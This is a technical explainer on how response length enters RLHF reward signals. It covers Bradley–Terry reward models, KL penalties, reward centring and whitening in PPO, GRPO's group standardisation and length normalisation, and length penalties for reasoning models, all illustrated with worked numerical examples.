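# Response length in reward signals: normalisation that depends on token count, and reward models trained on length-controlled pairs

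## How response length enters a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. People, or another model, compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward signal is the score together with any adjustments the algorithm makes to it before updating the language model. After this training, language models often write longer answers, and sometimes shorter ones, for reasons unrelated to quality. Length bias is a difference in reward or training weight that comes from length when quality is held fixed. It can come from the training algorithm's arithmetic, or from the comparisons if longer answers tend to win them.

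A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and carries on until it draws an end marker. Response length here means the number of tokens in an answer (some studies count words or characters instead). The policy, written π, is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over whole answers. The probability of an answer y is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

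log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

L is the response length in tokens. Much of the trouble with length comes from this sum, because it has four times as many terms for a 400-token answer as for a 100-token answer.

### From comparisons to a score

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model. Annotators then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, producing a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected answer. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, R(x, y).

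The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected | x) = σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points 0.95. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the loss is small when the chosen answer leads by a lot and large when it trails.

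The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*, adding any number c(x) to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, the accuracy on pairs, or the ranking of answers to that prompt. The comparisons therefore do not fix a zero point. A score of −3 means only that an answer is worse than one scoring −2 for the same prompt, not that it is bad.

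### The training loop

In each training cycle, the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score to get the answer's advantage. The update then raises the probability of an answer's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Without a baseline, a batch with scores between 7 and 9 would push every sampled answer upwards, including the worst. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer itself leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers must still sum to one. A well-chosen baseline also makes each update less noisy.

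Most versions of the loop also hold the policy near the reference model with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

maximise the average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers that the policy samples, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Where the baseline comes from varies. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains an additional network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops that network. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

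A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

If four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the answers' advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. GRPO then gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage, regardless of how much the token contributed to the reward.

### Three points of entry

Length can first enter the reward signal through the comparisons used to train the reward model. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 60% of preference pairs, and a reward model's score depends only on which answer is longer. If it scores both answers equally, it predicts a 50% chance that the longer one is chosen, and its loss is 0.693. If it gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.405, it predicts a 60% chance and its loss drops to 0.673. Training favours the bonus because it lowers the loss, even though a model that scores only length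 is a poor reward model. Real reward models' scores do track length, a pattern that *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports across 4,000 outputs.

Length can also enter between the reward model and the update, where an algorithm may centre the scores, rescale them, divide them by something or add penalties. One of these is the KL penalty, which implementations usually compute one token at a time. Each token adds its own term to the penalty, and since the expected term is never negative, longer answers tend to incur a larger penalty. How much this shortens answers in practice is unpredictable. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tripled the penalty coefficient in PPO from 0.04 to 0.12. Mean length after training fell from 230 to 120 tokens on web question answering, but only from 257 to 250 on technical questions from StackExchange, and on dialogue it rose slightly, from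 94 to 97.

Finally, the algorithm has to combine the losses of thousands of tokens, from answers of very different lengths, into one number. It can add them up or average them, and there is more than one way to average. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the updates of many methods in a common form that shows this choice. Each token has a "gradient coefficient", which sets the direction and size of its contribution to the update, and a separate factor of 1/L divides the contributions by the answer's length, L.

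Length can bias both the coefficient and the divisor, but the effects differ. In the earlier example, four answers had rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3. If the reward model adds a point for every 100 extra tokens, and one of the two poor answers is 400 tokens longer than the other three answers, the rewards become 1, 5, 3 and 3. The mean is then 3, and the advantages are −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0. Because length has changed the rewards, training now reinforces a poor answer, and the model learns nothing from either good one.

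Per-response averaging leaves the rewards unchanged and divides each answer's loss by its own token count. The advantages stay at −1, −1, +1 and +1, so neither poor answer gets a positive advantage. But if one poor answer has 100 tokens and the other has 500, each token of the longer one receives a fifth of the downward push. Length changes how much an answer weighs in the update, but not whether that answer is encouraged or discouraged. Over many updates, this can still alter how long the policy's answers become. The effect is easy to overlook because an audit of the reward model would find nothing wrong with the scores.

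### Dividing a score by length

When long answers score too high, dividing each score by the number of tokens and rewarding the policy per token is an obvious but flawed remedy.

| Case | Score | Tokens | Score divided by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores, better answer | +3 | 200 | 0.015 |
| Positive scores, worse answer | +2 | 100 | 0.020 |
| Negative scores, better answer | −2 | 100 | −0.020 |
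| Negative scores, worse answer | −3 | 200 | −0.015 |

Dividing a score by token count favours short answers when scores are positive and long answers when they are negative. An answer with a positive score that is twice as long as another must score more than twice as high to come out ahead, so the better answer can lose. Dividing a negative score by a larger token count brings it closer to zero, which can let a longer but worse answer win.

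This would matter less if the sign meant something, but Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point open. Shift every score for a prompt by c, and the divided score becomes

(R + c) / L = R / L + c / L

Dividing by length turns a constant c, which had no effect on comparisons between raw scores, into a term c / L that depends only on length. Adding 10 to the two negative scores in the table gives 8 and 7, which become 0.080 and 0.035 after division, so the better answer again scores higher. Two reward models that agree on every collected preference pair could therefore train policies in opposite directions once their scores are divided by length.

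### Why length is not just noise

Removing every statistical relation between length and reward would go too far. Singhal and colleagues point out that length may be a legitimate feature to optimise, since a longer answer may be more informative. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a debiasing method, lists among its limitations the open question of whether human preferences should have zero correlation with length, because people often rate fuller explanations higher and sometimes explicitly ask for longer answers.

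Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the useful part of length from the rest. They treat the quality of an answer as the sum of "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much the answer contains that one could not predict from the prompt. In their main experiments, GPT-4 wrote answers under various instructions and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But pasting the same answer three times, which triples the length without adding information, pushed the win rate below 50%, as did an instruction to pad the answer with broad, unrelated details. The additive split is an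 assumption, and having GPT-4 judge its own writing is not ideal, but additional length helped when it added content, as one would hope.

Human judges sometimes reward padding. Verbatim repetition is easy to spot, but *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) tested subtler padding in a randomised trial. Evaluators rated reviews of scientific papers, some of which the researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. The padded reviews got a mean score of 4.29, against 3.73 for the originals, and the effect was strongest on ratings of coverage. A reward model trained on judgements like these would learn to give padded responses higher scores.

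The aim is that length alone should not change the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They call a feature of an answer spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and all the other measured features are fixed. Otherwise, the feature is structurally relevant. Padding is spurious, for example, while a needed extra step in a proof is structurally relevant. The classification depends on which features are measured. If a researcher measures politeness and sycophancy but not informativeness, length will stand in for informativeness and so be classed as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and regard their classification as deliberately conservative.

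*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess quality, generated outputs at different intended quality levels, and the longer of two outputs was also the better one in 99.3% of cases. A reward model cannot learn from such pairs whether to reward length or quality. Returning annotators also judged versions in which the weaker output was longer, but this did not isolate length either, because rewriting an output to reach a word count may also change its quality.

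### Within-prompt and pooled correlation

Most audits of length bias report a correlation between length and reward, and there are two quite different ways to compute one. A pooled correlation throws answers to many prompts together. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. Singhal and colleagues, for instance, sample eight answers per prompt, compute the Pearson correlation within each set of eight, and take the mean. The two can disagree completely:

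| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A short factual question | 50, 100, 150 | 3, 2, 1 |
| A request for a long explanation | 400, 450, 500 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each prompt, longer answers score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers it is +0.86, because the second prompt's answers are longer and score higher. GRPO subtracts the mean score of each prompt's own group, so training on these scores would push towards shorter answers, even though the pooled correlation suggests it would lengthen them.

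The pooled correlation also depends on each prompt's zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not fix. Subtracting 5 from all three scores for the second prompt lowers the pooled correlation from +0.86 to −0.23 but leaves every within-prompt comparison unchanged. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six real reward models, but roughly none of the variance in the human ratings. These differences are useful for filtering data. When the same researchers subtracted an estimated mean for each prompt and then kept the top 30% of answers across the original HelpSteer set, the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But a constant shift in a prompt's scores cancels out when GRPO computes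 the advantage, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for GRPO.

A correlation pooled across many prompts can be misleading. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, reports a global correlation of 0.31 between length in characters and reward, but the longest of five candidates was preferred for only 30.8% of 5,000 prompts. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That seems fair, although chance alone would give 20%, so some preference for length, or for what comes with it, remains. Pooling can also hide a relation. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, the rank correlation between response length and sycophancy score was +0.178 over 1,200 responses. Within single categories of prompt it reached +0.548 and +0.510, and in one category it was −0.163. These groups are categories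 rather than single prompts, but pooling affects the correlation in the same way.

A length correction can reduce the pooled correlation between length and reward while making the correlation within prompts stronger. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method that removes the length trend from finished scores to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the mean absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four state-of-the-art models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in absolute size than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same method left all five models with positive correlations.

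## Centring and rescaling rewards

Before a reward reaches the policy, training code usually subtracts a mean from it and divides it by a standard deviation. Neither step changes which of two scores is larger, but subtracting the mean at every token makes the total amount subtracted depend on response length. If the standard deviation comes from only a few answers to one prompt, small length differences can also dominate the rescaled rewards.

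### Subtracting a mean once or at every token

Subtracting a mean μ once from each answer's score leaves the gaps between answers to a prompt unchanged.

PPO code often works with a reward at each token instead. The KL penalty contributes a small amount at every token, and the reward model's score arrives at the last one. Write r_t for the reward at token t and R for the sum over an answer of L tokens. Subtracting μ from each r_t and dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the token rewards, gives a new total:

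Σ (r_t − μ) / σ = (R − μL) / σ

Centring subtracts μ from an answer's total reward once for every token. Suppose the reward model's scores average zero and the KL penalty subtracts an average of 0.01 per token, so that μ = −0.01. Subtracting μ then adds 0.01 per token, so before the division by σ, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 200-token answer gains 2. On average, the KL penalty subtracted the same amounts from answers of those lengths, so centring cancels the penalty's average pressure towards short answers. If μ is positive, centring instead lowers the total by μ for every token.

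The sign of μ depends on the reward model's zero point, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary. Since μ is the total reward in the batch divided by the total number of tokens, it is positive whenever the average answer's total reward is positive. Take a batch of two answers with equal rewards:

| Total reward of each answer | μ | 100-token answer after centring | 200-token answer after centring |
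|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +0.02 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| −3 | −0.02 | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 4 = +1 |

The short and long answers are equally good in both rows, yet training favours the short one in the first row and the long one in the second. In general, adding a constant c to every score changes an answer's centred total by c(1 − L / L̄), where L is the answer's length and L̄ is the batch's mean length. Raising every score therefore helps answers that are shorter than average and hurts longer ones.

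PPO's value network, which predicts the reward still to come, can cancel only the predictable part of the shift. Shen and colleagues prove that rewards received before a token contribute nothing to that token's expected update, because they are already fixed when the policy chooses the token. Rewards received afterwards do contribute. If the policy emits the end marker, it receives no further shifts, and if it writes k more tokens, it receives −μ another k times. The value network can subtract the expected amount, but the policy still learns from the difference between stopping and continuing.

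### "Scale and don't shift"

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem before RLHF became common. *DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's notes on John Schulman's August 2017 talk "The Nuts and Bolts of Deep RL Research", gives this advice on rewards: "Scale and DON'T shift". Shifting, according to the notes, "affects agent's will to live" and changes how long one wants the agent to survive. The notes are second-hand, although Schulman is the lead author of PPO, and the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, its average reward is 1, and subtracting that average leaves it with no reward for staying up. If a robot instead loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, centring removes the penalty for taking longer.

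A language model's episode ends when it writes the end marker, as another agent's ends when it falls or reaches the goal, and the "will to live" becomes a tendency to keep writing.

Some guidance still recommends centring. PyTorch's *DEBUGGING RL*, a troubleshooting guide, suggests keeping rewards between −1 and 1 or normalising them with a running mean and standard deviation. Its reasons are that large rewards drown out small ones and make the value network's targets huge. Both are problems of scale, which division can fix without subtracting a mean. Subtracting a mean does no harm when every episode has the same number of steps, because every episode then loses the same total.

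### Whitening in PPO code

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs line by line what OpenAI's original 2019 RLHF code did. The code normalises in three places.

The method first sets the reward model's gain and bias so that scores for answers sampled from the original pretrained model have mean 0 and variance 1. This happens once per answer and gives the scores a definite zero point.

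During PPO, the code then "whitens" the token rewards in each minibatch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Because it sets `shift_mean=False`, the whitening function then adds the original mean back. The post's text describes this setting backwards, but the code it includes shows the mean being added back. In the post's test, nine numbers with a mean of 1.6 still have a mean of 1.6 after whitening.

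This looks like an implementation of Schulman's advice, but the algebra does not quite work out. The function divides the rewards by σ and then adds back a mean that it has not divided. The new total is

(R − μL) / σ + μL = R / σ + μL(1 − 1/σ)

Multiplying this by σ restores the original scale and gives R − (1 − σ)μL. Full centring would give R − μL, so adding the mean back removes a fraction σ of the length term. That fraction is probably small in RLHF, where most tokens have rewards near zero and only the last one receives a score. If scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and answers have 100 tokens, σ is about 0.1, and 90% of the length term remains. Dividing by σ without subtracting the mean would have removed the length term entirely.

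This did not matter in the 2019 code, because every answer had the same length and so received the same shift. For its tasks on writing style, the code sampled exactly 24 tokens per answer, even if an end marker appeared earlier. OpenAI's later summarisation code stops at the end marker, as Hugging Face notes, and most current systems do too. A developer who copies the 2019 whitening into such a system adds a length term that the original did not have. The term's direction may also change during training. The normalised scores average zero at first and rise as the policy improves. Once their average exceeds the average KL penalty, μ turns positive and the term starts to favour short answers.

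Finally, the code whitens the advantages with the same function it uses for token rewards, this time without adding the mean back. Subtracting the mean at every token does not, on average, cause the harmful length effect here that it does for rewards, because advantages do not accumulate across tokens. An advantage already summarises everything that follows a token, and the algorithm uses it only to weight that token's update. Subtracting a constant from it adds a term whose expected value is zero, by the argument that Shen and colleagues use for past rewards.

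### Rescaling whole answers

Standardising each answer's score once, as (R − m) / s, keeps the ranking of answers. It still changes training, because the KL penalty does not shrink along with the score. Maximising

(R − m) / s − β · KL

gives the same policy as maximising R − sβ · KL. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, dividing by it has the same effect as tripling the KL coefficient. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the effective coefficient is halved.

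Singhal and colleagues tested reward rescaling in 2023 as one of several ways to restrain length in PPO. They standardised each answer's score using moving averages of the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores over previous batches. The table gives mean lengths in tokens on their three datasets, and the share of comparisons in which simulated judges preferred the policy trained with rescaled rewards to standard PPO.

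| Dataset | Before PPO | Standard PPO | PPO with rescaled rewards | Win rate of rescaled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web question answering) | 100 | 230 | 128 | 49% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 249 | 46% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 | 94 | 82 | 41% |

On WebGPT, rescaling removed most of the growth in length with almost no loss in preference, and the difference from 50% was not statistically significant. The losses on Stack and RLCD were significant. The simulated judges may favour long answers, which would bias the results against any method that shortens them.

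The most likely explanation for the shorter answers is that rescaling changed the effective KL coefficient. In the same study, tripling the KL coefficient brought mean lengths on WebGPT and Stack to within eight tokens of those with rescaling. The reward model's scores were also close, at −0.06 with the tripled coefficient and −0.05 with rescaling on WebGPT, and 0.30 and 0.40 respectively on Stack. RLCD fits this explanation less well, since only rescaling shortened the answers there. Rescaling itself cannot have corrected a preference for length, because it multiplies every part of the score by the same factor. Consistent with this, Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for a similar proportion of the reward gain under all their changes to PPO.

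### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Singhal and colleagues computed the standard deviation of rewards over many batches, and it stayed fairly constant. GRPO computes a new one for each prompt, from a group of perhaps four to sixteen answers. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation can turn a negligible difference into a large one.

Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. The developer wants slightly shorter answers and gives each a reward of 1 − aL, where L is the number of tokens in the answer and a is a small penalty per token.

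| | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with a = 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Reward with a = 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Advantage in either case | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The second penalty is a hundred times weaker, but the advantages are identical. Both the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to a, so it cancels:

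A_i = (aL̄ − aL_i) / (a · std(L)) = (L̄ − L_i) / std(L)

*APR* (2026), which penalises redundant reasoning, derives the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is correct and warns that tuning the coefficient may have little effect in those groups. The cancellation is not exact, because implementations add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. But with ε at one millionth, the advantages in this example would halve only if the penalty fell to about nine billionths of a point per token.

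If the 400-token answer is wrong, its reward falls by 1. With a still at 0.00001, the three correct answers now have advantages of +0.580, +0.577 and +0.575, and the wrong one has −1.73. The gap between the 100-token and 300-token answers shrinks from 1.79 to 0.005. A developer who set the value of a by looking at prompts with both correct and wrong answers would conclude that the length penalty was almost inactive, but it would be the only training signal on every prompt that the policy answered correctly every time.

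This can happen without an explicit length penalty. If a reward model adds a thousandth of a point per 100 tokens, and the same four answers are equally good, the scores differ only by length and the advantages run from −1.34 for the shortest to +1.34 for the longest. An auditor would probably dismiss such a small slope. It has little effect when answers differ clearly in quality, because the quality differences then determine the standard deviation.

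Noise in real reward models dilutes the effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a score as true quality plus random error, and points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies the error when the answers' scores are close together. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.01, about nine times the spread that the length slope produces. Length then gives the longest answer an average advantage of roughly 0.15, compared with 0.0015 without the division. That is modest for one prompt, but it adds up over thousands of prompts because the length slope always favours longer answers, while random errors average out.

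When a group has only two answers, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes this effect. A one-token difference in length can then produce the same pair of advantages as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The paper also gives evidence that dividing by the standard deviation changes the result of training, though this evidence comes from a bonus for diverse answers rather than from length. The division changed the predicted final mix of answers by up to 0.19, and the results from trained 9-billion-parameter policies were within 0.01 of the predictions.

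### Length penalties for reasoning models

These interactions became a practical problem when developers began training reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. This takes a lot of compute, so developers add a length penalty to the correctness reward and usually pass the sum to GRPO.

When a length penalty also applies to wrong answers and every answer in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes their rewards, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tries to prove that, for two wrong answers, the advantage diverges to infinity as their lengths converge. This appears to be a mistake, because two unequal values always standardise to −1 and +1, and no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1). The advantage per token of difference does grow without limit, so the pressure to be the shorter answer does not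 fade as the lengths converge. The paper's proposed remedy, rewarding brevity only in correct answers, does not depend on the faulty step. Groups with only wrong answers then have equal rewards and produce no update.

The correctness reward already pushes wrong answers down whenever the group contains a correct one, which weakens the reason for keeping the penalty on them. That reason is that wrong answers are often the long ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) observed this in a 1.7-billion-parameter model under both GRPO's usual loss and an alternative called DRPO.

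A length penalty can also give correct answers a negative advantage, and the cause is subtracting the mean rather than dividing by the standard deviation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a group in which 15 of 16 answers are correct. The group's mean reward is then close to that of a correct answer, so a small penalty can push a long correct answer below it. If the correct answers average 1,000 tokens and the wrong one gets a reward of 0, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets a negative advantage once the penalty exceeds 0.11 points per thousand tokens. If only eight of the 16 were correct, the threshold would be 0.5. The paper concludes that keeping every good answer's advantage positive is infeasible, and instead sets the penalty so that a typical good answer has a positive advantage. A weaker penalty brought no consistent improvement.

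*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) objects to standardised length penalties because they penalise answers of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens as heavily as answers of 300 to 600, although hard problems may need the extra reasoning. It proposes a penalty that flattens out as answers get longer, but the flattening is lost if the reward is standardised again later. For example, if the penalty is proportional to the square root of length, correct answers of 7,000, 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tokens have advantages of +1.37, +0.42, −0.47 and −1.32 after GRPO standardises the rewards. These are almost the same as the advantages under a linear penalty on answers of 100 to 400 tokens.

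A tolerance band does better because it can reduce the reward differences caused by length to exactly zero. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to imitate human users and applies no penalty when an answer's length is within a set ratio of the real user's. Outside the band, the penalty rises linearly up to a cap. But the cap does not limit the penalty's effect in every group. If a group has four otherwise equal answers and only one falls outside the band, that answer's advantage is −1.73 whether its penalty is 0.4 or 0.01.

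Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the amplification deliberately in *RPO*. Their method saves computation by restarting the policy from part of an earlier answer, which makes the answers in a group more alike. They added a length-based reward so that even a group of correct answers would produce an update. With this method, the length reward raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 47.5% to 51.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 63.6% to 67.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In ordinary GRPO, it lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 47.8% and from 65.6% to 63.6%, respectively. They attribute this drop to the higher variance of length rewards when answers do not share an opening.

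Their formula suggests another reason. It multiplies the original reward by a factor that falls below 0.5 for any answer longer than the group's mean, then clips the result to between 0.5 and 1. If a wrong answer's original reward is 0, as it usually is, the clip raises it to 0.5. A correct answer of above-average length also ends up at 0.5, so it scores the same as a wrong one.

### Filtering groups, dropping the division, or normalising separately

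One solution is to discard the groups in which the amplification happens. *APR* does this by switching from GRPO to DAPO, a variant that filters out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The filter must use correctness, not total reward, because a length penalty makes the total rewards in such a group unequal. But the filter also removes the prompts that the policy always answers correctly, where shorter answers would be safest.

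Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. In the example with a = 0.00001, the advantages of the four correct answers then range from +0.0015 to −0.0015, so the tiny penalty has little effect. The evidence on this change is mixed, and little of it involves length. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that the change improved results with noisy reward-model scores but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Removing both the division by the standard deviation and GRPO's division by length gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. This improvement is about as large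 as the difference between the two runs.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *GDPO*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the model scored 0% on format, compared with 76.3% under standard GRPO.

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation but applies it to each reward separately. GRPO adds the rewards first, which loses information. With equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1, a correct answer over the length limit and a wrong answer within it both total 1, so they receive the same advantage. GDPO standardises the correctness and length rewards within each group, weights and adds the results, then standardises the sums across the batch.

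The table uses the earlier four answers of 100 to 400 tokens. GRPO uses the penalty a = 0.00001. GDPO gives length a weight of 0.1 and correctness a weight of 1, and the figures omit GDPO's last step.

| Answer | GRPO, all correct | GRPO, longest wrong | GDPO, all correct | GDPO, longest wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +1.34 | +0.580 | +0.13 | +0.71 |
| 200 tokens | +0.45 | +0.577 | +0.04 | +0.62 |
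| 300 tokens | −0.45 | +0.575 | −0.04 | +0.53 |
| 400 tokens | −1.34 | −1.732 | −0.13 | −1.87 |

Under GDPO, the gap between the 100-token and 300-token answers is 0.18 in both groups. The coefficient a now cancels everywhere, but the weight does not, because GDPO applies it after the division. The developer can therefore choose how strongly length counts, whereas under GRPO this depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in each group.

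The last step, dividing by the batch's standard deviation, can partly undo this. If the policy answers nearly every prompt in a batch correctly, most of the remaining variation in reward comes from length, and the division brings the length term back towards full strength. In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues used DAPO's filtering, which should make such batches rare.

Those runs used a length reward of 1 for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones, with 16 answers per prompt and 500 training steps. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, followed by the share of answers over the 4,000-token limit.

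| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on all three models, although all three still ended less accurate than they started. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced a smaller share of over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is fair for length but too strong for accuracy.

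Standardisation may have caused the low share of over-long answers. When only one of 16 answers exceeds the limit, its length term is −3.87, the largest penalty possible in a group of that size. When every answer is within the limit, the length term creates no pressure to shorten, whereas a linear penalty still favours shorter answers.

Adjusting the weights gave only coarse control over length. When Liu and colleagues reduced the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of over-long AIME answers barely changed under either method. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since writing less is easier than solving contest problems. In the smallest model's runs, the policy had nearly maximised the length reward within the first 100 steps, while correctness dipped.

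Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* recommends the same condition. With it, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the length limit. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. Changing the reward weights also had a more predictable effect under this condition, and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

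## Dividing the loss by response length in GRPO

GRPO can favour some response lengths over others even when the rewards ignore length. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, one that has only learned to continue text. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training while its accuracy rose, and many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the growth may be a side effect of GRPO's loss, which divides each answer's contribution by its length.

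### Deriving the weight A / |o|

For a question q, GRPO samples G answers o₁, …, o_G and maximises

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1 / |o_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_i,t · A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and A_i is the answer's advantage. The ratio ρ_i,t is the current policy's probability for token t divided by that of the policy that sampled the answer. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one round of training.

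Suppose the update is on-policy, so the policy that it changes is the same one that sampled the answers. Every ρ then equals 1 and the clipping does nothing. The derivative of ρ_i,t is the derivative of the token's log-probability, because ∇π / π = ∇ log π. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so A_i moves outside the inner sum, and the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer:

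∇J = (1/G) Σ_i (A_i / |o_i|) · ∇ log π(o_i | q)

The ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with A_i in place of A_i / |o_i|. Dividing each answer's loss by its length is therefore equivalent to dividing its advantage by that length. If the developer takes several update steps on the same answers, the ratios drift from 1, clipping removes some tokens from the gradient, and the equivalence is only approximate.

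This example has four answers to one question, two correct and two wrong. For the last column, we assume that one update changes each answer's probability by ten times its weight.

| Answer | Advantage | Advantage divided by length | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +10% |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +2.5% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −10% |
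| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −2.5% |

The short correct answer gains most, and the long wrong answer loses least. After this update, the mean length of correct answers falls from 250 to 245 tokens, and the mean length of wrong answers rises from 250 to 256. With the same divisor for every answer, neither mean would change. The effect also depends on how much lengths vary, since GRPO penalises wrong answers of the same length equally.

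The mean over all four answers stays at 250 tokens because the correct and wrong answers started with the same lengths. More often, the wrong answers are longer. With correct answers of 100 and 200 tokens and wrong ones of 300 and 400, the same kind of update reduces the overall mean from 250 to 244 tokens, compared with 246 under a constant divisor of 250. Dividing by length therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, but it does not necessarily make answers longer overall.

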